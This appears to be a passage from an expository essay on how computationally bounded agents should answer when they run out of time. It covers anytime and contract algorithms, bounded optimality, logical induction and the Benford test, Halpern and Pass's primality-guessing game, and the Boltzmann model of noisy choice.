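In the first exchange, the courier drops the long legs from A to D and from C to F, connects A to C and D to F, and reverses the order of the stops in between. Every row of the table is a tour it could set out on. If someone interrupts it after three exchanges, it has a tour of 6.83 blocks, whereas a random order of the six stops averages 8.45 blocks.

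This courier happened to start with a bad tour, so after only one exchange its tour is still slightly worse than a random one would be on average. A partial result is therefore not always better than a random answer. The courier could reduce this risk by generating several random tours at the start and improving the shortest.

Boddy and Dean ran their version on simulated grids of streets and obstacles to measure the profile. When they let the exchanges run until none shortened the tour, the tours were on average within 2% of the optimal length. The courier also plans its path between one stop and the next. It can travel without planning a path, going around obstacles as it meets them, but this takes about three times as long. A partly planned path saves travel time in proportion to the time spent planning it, whereas improving the tour brings large gains early and small ones later.

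### Profiles with a single jump

Dean and Boddy sort performance profiles into classes, and the random-answer model fits one that they call "one-shot improvement". A procedure in this class has a value of zero until it has run for some time τ, and its full value from then on. For a single question in the random-answer model, the profile is

accuracy = 1/k before τ steps, and 1 from τ steps onwards.

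The only difference is the starting level, which is 1/k instead of zero. So the random-answer model is a special case of the theory of performance profiles. An average over many questions with different values of τ can still rise smoothly.

On some problems, an agent that runs out of computation before finishing can do no better than a random guess. Suppose it must say whether 1,000 coin flips contain an even number of heads. After counting 999 of them, it still has only an even chance of being right, because the last flip decides the answer. On other problems, unfinished work helps very little. An agent that has tried half of a lock's 160,000 combinations without success has raised its chance of guessing the right one only from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 80,000.

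A small change in the question can give a different profile. If the agent must say whether most of the 1,000 flips were heads, it can count the first 500, name whichever side is ahead, and be right about three quarters of the time. The data and the counting are the same for both questions, so whether a random fallback wastes anything depends on the question as well as the program.

Dean and Boddy thought one-shot procedures would rarely be satisfactory for planning. They expected such procedures to do well if the time available hardly varies, the designer has tuned the procedure to that time, and the robot seldom has to deal with several events at once. They also expected good results if a nearly optimal answer takes only a small part of the time usually available. In either case the program nearly always finishes, so what it returns when it runs out of time hardly matters.

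### Algorithms that need to know their deadline

Some programs, called contract algorithms, give good answers only if their running time is set in advance. A chess program given exactly one minute can choose how many moves to look ahead so that it finishes in time. If someone stops it after 30 seconds, it may have analysed half of its possible moves in depth and the other half not at all. According to *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020), a contract algorithm's output may be meaningless if it stops before the agreed time.

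An agent that knows its step budget B at the start can run a contract algorithm for B steps. If B is unknown, the agent can run the algorithm with a contract of one step, then start again with a contract of two steps, then four, then eight, and so on. When someone interrupts it, it returns the result of the longest run it has completed. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) traces this general method to a 1991 paper by Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein.

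This wastes time because the agent repeats earlier work and, if interrupted, loses the run in progress. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends.

| Length of current run | Step at which it ends | Longest run completed before then | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

If the longest completed run has 2^i steps, the next run ends at step 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(i+1), which is 2^(i+2) − 1. The ratio of that time to the longest completed run is 4 − 1/2^i, which approaches 4 but never reaches it. So at any moment after the first step, the agent has an answer at least as good as a contract run lasting a quarter of the elapsed time would have given. Researchers call the worst ratio of elapsed time to longest completed run the acceleration ratio. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018)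 explains it as a comparison with an ideal algorithm that knows in advance when it will be interrupted and spends all the available time on one run.

Doubling is the best choice among schedules that grow by a constant factor. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a ratio that approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for b = 1.5 and b = 3 and reaches its minimum of 4 at b = 2. No other kind of schedule has a ratio below 4 either, and according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4.

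The factor of four applies to time, and its effect on answer quality depends on the profile. If most of the improvement comes early, a quarter of the time may give an answer that is nearly as good. With a one-shot profile, an agent working on a problem that needs τ steps may have no answer to return until almost 4τ.

The construction also needs a fallback for interruptions that come before the first run has ended, when the agent has no result to return. It must then give a default or random answer, so even an agent that uses its partial results may need to guess at the start.

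### Horvitz's requirements

Computer scientists usually analyse algorithms by how long they take to finish. Eric Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, objected that this treats a solution as worthless until it is complete. He was working on medical systems, where a rough probability of a disease is often useful and a delay can harm the patient. He proposed several properties that reasoning under limited resources should have.

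Horvitz measures computation by the resource fraction, the time the agent gets divided by the time a complete solution needs. He distinguishes the value of the result itself from its value net of the costs of computing it. His requirements are these:

- Value dominance: there should be ranges of the resource fraction over which more computation increases the net value.
- Value continuity: a small change in the resource fraction should cause only a small change in value. Horvitz calls the resulting gradual loss of value, as the agent gets less time, graceful degradation.
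- Bounded optimality: the agent should choose the strategy with the highest net value from those it has, given the problem and the time.

He adds that if the agent meets the last two requirements, the value of its result converges on the optimal value as the resource fraction approaches one.

On a single question with k possible answers and a prize V, an agent with a random fallback has an expected prize of V/k if it has less than the resources it needs, and V if it has all of them. This violates value continuity, because the last step adds V(1 − 1/k) at once. Horvitz allows for small jumps, since computers work in discrete steps, but this jump is the whole benefit of computing. The agent also reaches the optimal value without converging on it, since with 99.9% of the necessary time it does no better than with none.

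Value dominance also fails if computation time counts against the answer's value. Each additional step then reduces the net value, except the one that completes the program. A random fallback can still satisfy bounded optimality, because the agent may have no better strategy. In the coin-flip example, no fallback would make the decline graceful, so the jump comes from the problem itself.

Horvitz himself wrote that, under severe time pressure, a stored rule may be worth more than anything a system could compute. His hypothetical example is a system that advises on an intensive care patient whose respiratory symptoms are changing rapidly, so every delay does some harm. At first this harm is small enough for a slow simulation to be the best method, because its estimates become more precise in the long run. If the patient develops critical signs of poor oxygenation, the system should switch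 to a rougher method that improves faster at first. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, it may do best to apply a stored rule at once. An expert carefully prepared this rule as a default, so it can be much better than a random choice of treatment.

### The value of another step

So far the budget has been fixed from outside. In many situations the agent can decide when to stop, and each further step delays its action. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Computational Limits*, plots an example in which the quality of the best answer rises with time and the penalty for waiting grows linearly. The net value peaks after about 2.5 units of time, which is when the agent should act. After 4.3 units it is lower than if the agent had acted on its initial guess without thinking.

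A simple rule is to take another step if the expected improvement outweighs the harm from the delay. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, describe a version by Russell and Eric Wefald. At each moment, the agent has a default action, which is what it would do if it had to act now. It can take that action or carry out another computation, which might change the default. A computation that could not change the action has no value, however much the agent would learn from it.

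The rule can go wrong if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose the courier takes as long to find each exchange as to travel half a block. The first exchange shortens the tour by only 0.47 blocks, so a courier that considers one exchange at a time sets out immediately on the 9.30-block tour. Finding all four exchanges would take as long as travelling 2 blocks but would shorten the tour by 3.30, so the courier would finish after the equivalent of 8 blocks, including the planning. If finding each exchange took as long as travelling a full block, however, setting out at once would be the best plan.

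Looking one step ahead works well when returns diminish, because if the next step isn't worth taking, later ones won't be either. It fails with a one-shot profile, where no step before the last improves the answer, so the agent would never start. The agent has to compare the value of the resources the whole computation would use with V(1 − 1/k), the amount by which a finished answer beats a guess. If it knows that the resources for τ steps are worth more than this, or that τ exceeds its budget, it should guess immediately. In the second case, spending the budget before guessing would gain it nothing.

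Uncertainty about τ changes this. Suppose a four-option question is worth 10 units and every 1,000 steps cost 1 unit. Half of these questions take 1,000 steps and half take a million, and the agent can't tell them apart in advance. Running the program for 1,000 steps is worth the 1 unit it costs, because it has an even chance of raising the expected prize from 2.5 units to 10. If the program hasn't finished by then, the agent knows that finishing would cost another 999 units, so it should stop and guess. The best plan is then exactly the random-answer model with a step budget of 1,000, provided the unfinished run contains no clue to the answer.

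### The best program for a given machine

Standard decision theory asks which action is best. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that this sets a standard no real machine can meet, because finding the best action takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. They propose to ask instead which program is best for the machine. If L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the average utility of program l on M across a set of environments E, a bounded-optimal agent runs

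l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E).

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. It is bounded-optimal by definition, though nobody knows which program it is. Horvitz used the same term for choosing among the strategies an agent already has, while Russell and Subramanian applied it to the design of the whole program.

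They can find the best program in a much simpler setting, where an agent runs decision rules one after another and, at the deadline, acts on the best rule it has completed. In one example, a quick rule takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, a middle rule takes 5 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.5, and a slow rule takes 7 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. An agent that runs the quick rule and then the middle one has a 50% chance of acting on the quick rule and a 30% chance of acting on the middle one, so its expected reward is 0.25.

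In Russell and Subramanian's model, the agent has no answer to return until it has completed a rule. Letting it make a guess that takes no time changes which program is best.

| Program | No guess | Guess worth 0.1 | Guess worth 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Middle rule only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Slow rule only | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.385 |
| Quick rule, then middle rule | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.325 |

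Without a guess, running the quick rule first does no harm, because it gives the agent something to fall back on. A guess worth 0.1 partly serves as that fallback, and the agent does better to start with the middle rule. With a guess worth 0.25, the slow rule is best, because an early interruption loses the agent less. A designer therefore has to choose the fallback and the computation together.

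The best program in this setting always includes a guess that takes no computation time if the deadline might come before any better rule has finished. The guess doesn't have to be random. V is an average over environments with known probabilities, so the Bayesian argument against randomising applies, and the best default answer does at least as well as a random draw. A random fallback has a clear advantage only under a worst-case measure, such as the one Russell and Subramanian also define, which takes the lowest value a program achieves in any environment of a given complexity.

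Their main application is a machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to bins. It jams if it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives. To prevent this, it falls back on a rule that takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin. Choosing a destination bin at random would also prevent a jam, but with k bins its expected value would be only 1/k, so the best program would do this only if a rejected letter were worth even less.

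In simulations, Russell and Subramanian compared a machine running the best sequence of rules with one running the best single rule. Both could fall back on rejecting a letter. Slower rules were more accurate, and letters arrived at unpredictable intervals. At the best setting, about six letters a minute, the sequence had an advantage of about 7% with the same computing power. The single-rule machine is one-shot, like the random-answer model, but it rejects the letter instead of guessing. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable, which agrees with Dean and Boddy's expectation that one-shot procedures suit predictable deadlines.

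Russell and Subramanian also use the doubling schedule to build a program that doesn't depend on the distribution of deadlines. It runs the best rule for a deadline of 1 second, then the best rules for deadlines of 2, 4 and 8 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, this program completes the slow rule in under three seconds, while the quick-then-middle program on the original machine needs seven seconds to reach a reward of 0.5.

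### Deciding when to stop takes time too

An agent that weighs the value of every further step has to use some of its steps to do so. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. If the agent also had to decide how long to think about how long to think, it would face an infinite regress. Horvitz saw the same regress and concluded that designers would have to limit this kind of reasoning. The random-answer model avoids the problem because a counter stops the program after B steps, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop.

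The objection counts against elaborate stopping rules but has little force against returning the best answer so far. The courier can use the same counter, stop after B steps and follow its current tour. This requires only enough memory for one tour and, if tours can also get worse during the search, a comparison each time it finds a new one.

If the agent reconsiders when to stop, it can do so rarely. Suppose that one check takes as much time as ten steps of search. Checking after every step would leave one eleventh of the time for search. Checking after every 1,000 steps uses about 1% of the time, and the agent overshoots the right stopping point by fewer than 1,000 steps. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* describes a way to plan the checks that accounts for the time they take and for later steps, which also avoids the mistake of the courier that looks only one exchange ahead.

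Bounded optimality shifts most of the work to the designer, who can calculate a stopping rule before the agent faces any question. For the mail sorter, this means finding the best sequence of rules and using it for every letter. The calculation isn't always easy. With an arbitrary distribution of deadlines, Russell and Subramanian's method takes time proportional to the square of the number of rules multiplied by their total running time. But the designer only has to do this calculation once for millions of letters.

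An agent that faces an unfamiliar question only once has no such advantage. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that designing a program for a single decision is the same as choosing the best deliberation for it, so the computation spent finding a good stopping rule serves only that decision. A fixed budget is then a sensible choice. The agent still has to return something when the budget runs out. If it has a partial result that beats a guess, returning that result takes no more computation than drawing a random answer.

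## The case for informed guesses and for declining to answer

The courier in the previous section could fall back on its current tour because its unfinished work was already a usable answer. Many computations give no usable answer until they finish. An agent that runs out of steps on one of these may still know how similar questions usually turn out, and it can base its guess on that. If a wrong answer would do serious harm, it can also decline to answer.

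The first digits of large numbers make a good example, because they can be hard to compute and are far from evenly spread. Under Benford's law, the digit d comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The powers of 3 follow this law because the fractional parts of their base-10 logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1. A number starts with 1 if this fractional part lies between 0 and log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301, so about 30.1% of the powers of 3 start with 1. Only about 4.6% start with 9.

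Suppose an agent has to name the first digit of a large, randomly chosen power of 3, but runs out of computation steps before it can work out the answer.

| Fallback | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Draw uniformly from 1 to 9 | 11.1% |
| Draw from the true frequencies | 16.5% |
| Always answer 1 | 30.1% |

In the second row, the agent answers 1 on 30.1% of the questions and is right on 30.1% of those, answers 2 on 17.6% and is right on 17.6% of those, and so on for all nine answers. Its overall accuracy is the sum of the squares of these nine percentages, which is 16.5%.

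The agents in the second and third rows can hold the same beliefs, but answering at random nearly halves the second-row agent's score.

Beliefs also matter when two agents give the same answer. Imagine two agents that always guess that the first digit is 1. One relies on Benford's law, while the other considers all nine digits equally likely and picks 1 because it comes first on its list. If someone offers them a choice between $0.20 and a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 1, the agent using Benford's law should take the ticket, which it values at $0.30. The other agent should take the money, because it values the ticket at only $0.11.

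### The Benford test

An agent that has never heard of Benford's law would have to learn from experience that a first digit of 1 has a frequency of 30.1%. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, turned this into a test for any method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements under a time limit. The test uses a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the third number's first digit.

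For each n, the program must quickly give a probability that the nth number starts with a 1. It passes if these probabilities approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that writing 0.30103 into the program is an easy way to pass, so they also define a generalised test. In this test, the program must find the right probability for every sequence of statements whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin.

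Their definition of "looks like" allows for limited computation. Take a sequence of statements that are all provable or disprovable, and let a program k bits long pick some of them within a time limit. Let r be the share of true statements among the first m that it picks. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every such program and every m of at least 3,

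|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m.

Real coin flips would almost surely satisfy this condition. A sequence that alternates between true and false does not satisfy it for p = 1/2, because a short program can pick out just the true statements by taking every other one. The left side then stays at 1/2 while the right side shrinks towards zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues then give an algorithm that passes the generalised test. It tries many candidate probabilities for a statement and checks each one against the classes of statements defined by short programs that accept the statement. For each class, it searches for a second short program such that, among the statements both programs accept, the share of true ones is close to the candidate. It can use only statements it has had time to settle. A candidate scores badly on a class if the best match is poor or needs a long second program. The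 algorithm returns the candidate whose worst score is best.

According to the theorem, the algorithm's output converges to p for every irreducible pattern. The paper assumes, without proof, that the Benford statements form such a pattern. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the output for any particular n. The proof relies on the algorithm having settled many earlier statements in the same sequence, which in the Benford case means working out the first digits of numbers that nobody expects to compute. A person who answers "about 30%" gets there much faster by assuming that these numbers behave like other powers of 3.

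### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

The usual laws of probability rule out such estimates, since an agent that obeys them must be as sure of every digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replace these laws with a weaker requirement, which they state in terms of a market.

Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the statement is the share's price, and the agent must buy and sell at that price. Every day the agent may revise its prices, and a slow process publishes more theorems. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its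 prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists and that every logical inductor learns base rates. Suppose a sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency p, meaning that p is the long-run share of true statements in every subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the inductor's own probabilities. Then the probability that the inductor gives to the nth statement on day n approaches p as n grows.

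Suppose one in ten of a series of remote digits of π is a 7, and the agent keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents. A trader can buy whenever the price is below 9 cents. Its buying rule cannot single out digits that are less likely to be 7, so one in ten of its shares will pay $1, and it gains at least a cent per share on average. By limiting how many unsettled shares it holds, it can keep its risk bounded while its gains grow forever. By definition, a logical inductor does not allow this, so its prices can be that low only finitely many times. The same argument with a trader that sells shares rules out prices that stay too high.

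A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it can check each case. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The total probability that the inductor gives these three outputs for input n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on that input would take until a much later day.

These results hold only in the limit, and no computable formula gives the time by which the agent's prices will become accurate. If a formula gave, for any statement and any threshold below a dollar, a day by which the statement's price would exceed that threshold if it were provable, one could find out whether the statement is provable by checking its price on those days. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable statement stays below some level short of a dollar, so it would eventually miss a threshold. But no program can decide provability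 for every statement in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimate of the computation it will need. The random-answer model is much cruder, but it gives an expected accuracy for every step budget.

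### Learning which promises to believe

A logical inductor produces probabilities, but a bounded agent also has to choose. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and an option that pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and take whichever option pays more. If nobody can compute it, and remote digits are as unpredictable as coin flips, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

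Their theory covers an agent that faces an endless series of such choices. Each time, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward, which is always between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is any rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed its recommendations often enough to show that it breaks its promises. The total shortfall in these tests must grow without limit.

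Oesterheld and colleagues show how the conditions work together in repeated bets on digits of π. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment x_t or the value of a remote binary digit. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x_t. This promise is always met, so the agent can estimate less than x_t only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, following it earns 0.5 on average, which is more than it promises. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least x_t or 0.5, whichever is larger. Since its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it must earn that much. It can do so only by betting on the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and taking the payment when x_t is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share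 of rounds.

If the payments are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this rule earns 0.625 per round. An agent that knows just as little about the next digit but picks one of the two options at random earns only 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The hypothesis that promises the highest reward wins, and the agent follows its recommendation. The winner pays the promised amount out of its wealth and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 from the digits loses an average of 0.3 each time it wins, and soon cannot afford to bid. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but has an infinite total, so the agent never stops testing any of them altogether.

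They prove that such an agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as that of any option with a guaranteed payoff, if a fast program can identify the option and its guarantee. The same is true of options whose payoffs are unpredictable to the agent but have a known average. The agent's early choices can be arbitrarily bad. It must converge on even odds for binary digits of π but need not start with them. It also generally needs more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. If it must consider every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit, it cannot itself run within that limit, except in trivial cases. The 2015 algorithm likewise takes longer than the programs it uses to look for patterns.

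Neither condition requires the agent to randomise. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly reject theories in which a rational agent has to do so.

### What is left for random answers

A uniform belief is right if all options are equally common and no efficient method beats the base rate. This may be true of the digits of π, though Oesterheld and colleagues know of no result that settles whether one can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. If one can't, an agent that picks a decimal digit at random would be right 10% of the time, and so would an agent that always answers 7.

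A uniform draw had one clear advantage over a default in the worst case, because an examiner who knows the default can choose questions it gets wrong. Pseudorandomness removes much of this advantage. If the examiner has no more computing power than the agent, no rule it can run will find a series of positions where 7 comes up less than 10% of the time in the long run, and it would have to know the digits to keep the default's score at zero.

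If some options are more common than others, as with leading digits, a uniform draw scores less than the best fixed answer. It still has some value for an agent whose information may be wrong. Someone who mistakenly believes that 9 is the most common first digit of powers of 3, and so always says 9, will be right 4.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for a uniform draw. The theories of learning guarantee that an agent will eventually correct such a mistake, but this is little help on its first question.

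### A game in which mistakes are expensive

So far, wrong answers have carried no penalty. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) describe a game in which the player receives a random odd number n bits long and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up wins $1. In traditional game theory, which ignores the effort of computing, the player should always work out the answer. Halpern and Pass expect that most people would give up once n is large, because working out the answer would earn them only $1 more than giving up.

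A player who flips a coin can expect to lose $499, whatever the number. A player who always says "composite" is right far more often, and the prime number theorem shows how often. Among numbers near x, about one in ln x is prime. The natural logarithm of an n-bit number is about 0.693n, and restricting the choice to odd numbers doubles the share of primes. The chance that the number is prime is therefore about

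p = 2 / (0.693n),

and the answer "composite" is worth 2 − 1,002p dollars on average.

| Length in bits | Chance of a prime | Coin flip | "Composite" | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% | −$499 | −$27 | $1 |
| 1,000 | 0.29% | −$499 | −$0.89 | $1 |
| 3,000 | 0.096% | −$499 | $1.04 | $1 |
| 10,000 | 0.029% | −$499 | $1.71 | $1 |

For a 1,000-bit number, answering "composite" is right 99.7% of the time but still loses money on average. It beats giving up only when p, the chance that the number is prime, falls below 1 in 1,002, which happens at about 2,900 bits. So a player who does no computation should give up on shorter numbers and answer "composite" on longer ones.

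In general, suppose a correct answer gains V, a wrong one loses L and declining gains S. Answering is better than declining if the chance of being right is above (S + L)/(V + L). In this game the threshold is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. In a test where wrong answers and blanks both score zero, the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. If a four-option test takes off a third of a point for each wrong answer, the threshold is 1/4, and a blind guess is worth the same as a blank.

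### An unfinished search is evidence

A random fallback also ignores the fact that the steps ran out. In the primality game, that fact can change the best answer.

Suppose a player divides a 10,000-bit number by every prime up to one million and finds no factor. This test rules out most composite numbers but no primes of that size. By Mertens' theorem, the share of all numbers with no prime factor up to z is about 0.561/ln z. For z = 1,000,000, this is 4.1% of all numbers, or 8.1% of odd numbers. Out of a million odd 10,000-bit numbers, about 81,300 will pass the test, and about 289 of those are prime. A number that passes has about a 0.36% chance of being prime, more than twelve times the 0.029% chance for an odd number of that size before the test.

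Before the divisions, "composite" was the best answer and was worth $1.71. It is now worth about −$1.60, so the player should give up. The number is still almost certainly composite, but the player is no longer sure enough to risk $1,000.

This reversal happens very early. If none of the 13 odd primes up to 43 divides the number, giving up is already the better choice, though only by about two cents. In general, if the search has found no divisor up to z, and z is small compared with the number, the chance that the number is prime is about 1.78 · ln z / (0.693n).

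The full plan is to divide by the primes up to a million, answer "composite" if a factor turns up, and use a fallback if none does. The plan uses the fallback on only 8.1% of the numbers, but the choice of fallback determines whether the plan makes money.

| Fallback when no factor turns up | Average result |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | −$38.72 |
| "Composite" | $1.71 |
| Give up | $1.92 |

With "composite" as the fallback, the divisions are pointless, because the player answers "composite" whatever the result. Giving up when the divisions don't settle the question earns the player 21 cents more on average. If the nearly 80,000 divisions cost more than that, the player should skip them and answer "composite" straight away.

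Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, use different stakes. A correct answer about whether a number is prime wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. They suggest that many people would pass on all but simple numbers. But passing is best only if the probability that the number is prime is within 0.05 percentage points of one half. Only about 3.7% of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so guessing "not prime" for a random number in that range wins about $925 on average, without any computation.

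An unsuccessful search for a factor again changes the odds. After trying every prime up to 1,000 without finding one, the player should put the chance that the number is prime at about 46%, and after every prime up to 10,000, at about 61%. The best answer therefore switches from "not prime" to "prime" before the computation finishes. A coin flip is about as good as either answer close to the switch, but it is a poor choice at most other stopping points.

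In practice, computers rarely need a fallback when deciding whether a number is prime because, as Halpern and Pass note, randomised primality tests are fast and almost always right. Unlike a fallback that guesses at random, these tests use randomness to help find the answer.

### Uncertainty about arithmetic

It is not obvious how a decision theory should treat a player who is unsure whether a given number is prime. One program just prints "prime", and another just prints "composite". One of them is correct and takes almost no time, so a theory that recommends the best program would recommend that one, even though the player doesn't know which it is.

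Halpern and Pass solve this by assigning probabilities to states of the world, including mathematically impossible ones, such as states where a composite number is prime or a program finishes earlier than it really would. The player then picks the program with the highest expected payoff across all the states. That program may run a quick test and decline to answer if the test gives no result in time.

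*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* raises a difficulty for such models. An agent needs computation to make its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so estimates made under a time limit cannot be expected to obey them. The statistician I. J. Good called these estimates "dynamic probabilities". In the primality game, giving a composite number a 0.36% chance of being prime breaks the laws, which require a probability of zero. But 0.36% is still the right figure for setting a policy, because that share of the numbers that survive the divisions are prime. A designer can calculate it once and store it, so the player needs no further computation to use it. A one-off question that belongs to no obvious class may have no such frequency to rely on.

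### Yes, no and "?"

The standard logical model of knowledge has a related problem, because it implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows which numbers are prime. In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed defining what an agent knows by what it can compute. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives a version in which the agent has a procedure that takes a statement and returns "Yes" if the agent can compute that the statement is true, "No" if the agent can compute that it is false, and "?" otherwise. The agent knows a statement exactly when the procedure returns "Yes", so it can know some axioms without knowing a theorem that follows from them.

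A procedure is sound if its definite answers are correct, and complete for a statement if it always returns "Yes" or "No". Trial division with a step budget is sound. Asked whether a number is composite, it returns "Yes" when it finds a factor, "No" when it has tried every possible factor, and "?" when its steps run out. It is complete only for numbers it can settle within the budget. A random fallback replaces every "?" with "Yes" or "No", which makes the procedure complete but no longer sound. Replacing every "?" with "Yes" has the same effect, but produces far fewer mistakes on long numbers. The procedure stays sound if the player declines to answer when it returns "?".

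Soundness puts no condition on "?", so a sound procedure may return it for any reason, even just to avoid computing an answer. The logic also does not distinguish "?" from "No". According to *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, both mean that the agent does not know the statement. The difference matters a lot to someone who has to act on the output, because a "No" to "is this number composite?" means that the number is certainly prime, while a "?" may mean that it is almost certainly not prime.

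*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that the framework is so general that it yields no interesting laws of knowledge unless one restricts which procedures the agent may use. The agent also can't decide whether to guess from a "?" alone, because the right choice depends on how far the search got before it failed. In the game with 10,000-bit numbers, a player who gets "?" after dividing by 3, 5 and 7 should answer "composite", and one who gets it after dividing by every prime up to a million should give up.

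## Random cut-off or noisy choice: two models of error compared

Most of the agents so far have made mistakes because they could not finish a computation. A rival approach has no cut-off. It treats every choice as noisy and makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The usual version is the Boltzmann model, which borrows its formula from statistical physics. If option a has value U(a), the agent chooses it with probability

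P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · U(b)).

The sum runs over all the options, and β is the agent's sensitivity to value. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. With two options and β = 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 unit more, and 95% if it is worth 3 units more. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, trace the model to a 1959 book by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and count it among the most widely used models of bounded rationality.

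### Where the formula comes from

One derivation of the Boltzmann model assumes that the agent perceives each option's value with a random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann model. Smaller errors give a larger β. The derivation does not explain why the agent misjudges the values.

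Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive the formula from a limit on information processing. The agent starts with a probability Q(a) for each option, and deliberation changes these into new probabilities P(a). The agent chooses P to maximise

Σ_a P(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · Σ_a P(a) · log(P(a)/Q(a)).

The first sum is the expected value of the choice. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting point, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of movement. In the solution, P(a) is proportional to Q(a) · exp(β · U(a)), which is the Boltzmann model if Q is uniform.

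The logarithm comes from modelling search as an agent drawing options at random until it hits a target. Ortega and colleagues require that the effort of successive stages of narrowing down add up. The probabilities of success multiply, so effort must be proportional to a logarithm. Finding one option in 100 then counts as twice as much effort as finding one in 10.

They also give a procedure that produces these choices. The agent draws an option from Q and accepts it with probability exp(β · (U(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest value available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In their simulation, the agent chooses among a million options whose values are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With β = 50, it would inspect about 100 options on average and obtain a value of about 0.98. Doubling β roughly doubles the number of inspections, but the agent would need no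 more inspections for a billion options with the same spread of values than for a million. The sensitivity β can therefore represent the amount of search, which is the best reason to treat the Boltzmann model as a model of limited computation.

The model is also easy to fit. The log odds of choosing one option over another are β times the difference in their values, so anyone who knows the values can estimate β from choice frequencies. Every option has a positive probability, so no single foolish choice can refute the model.

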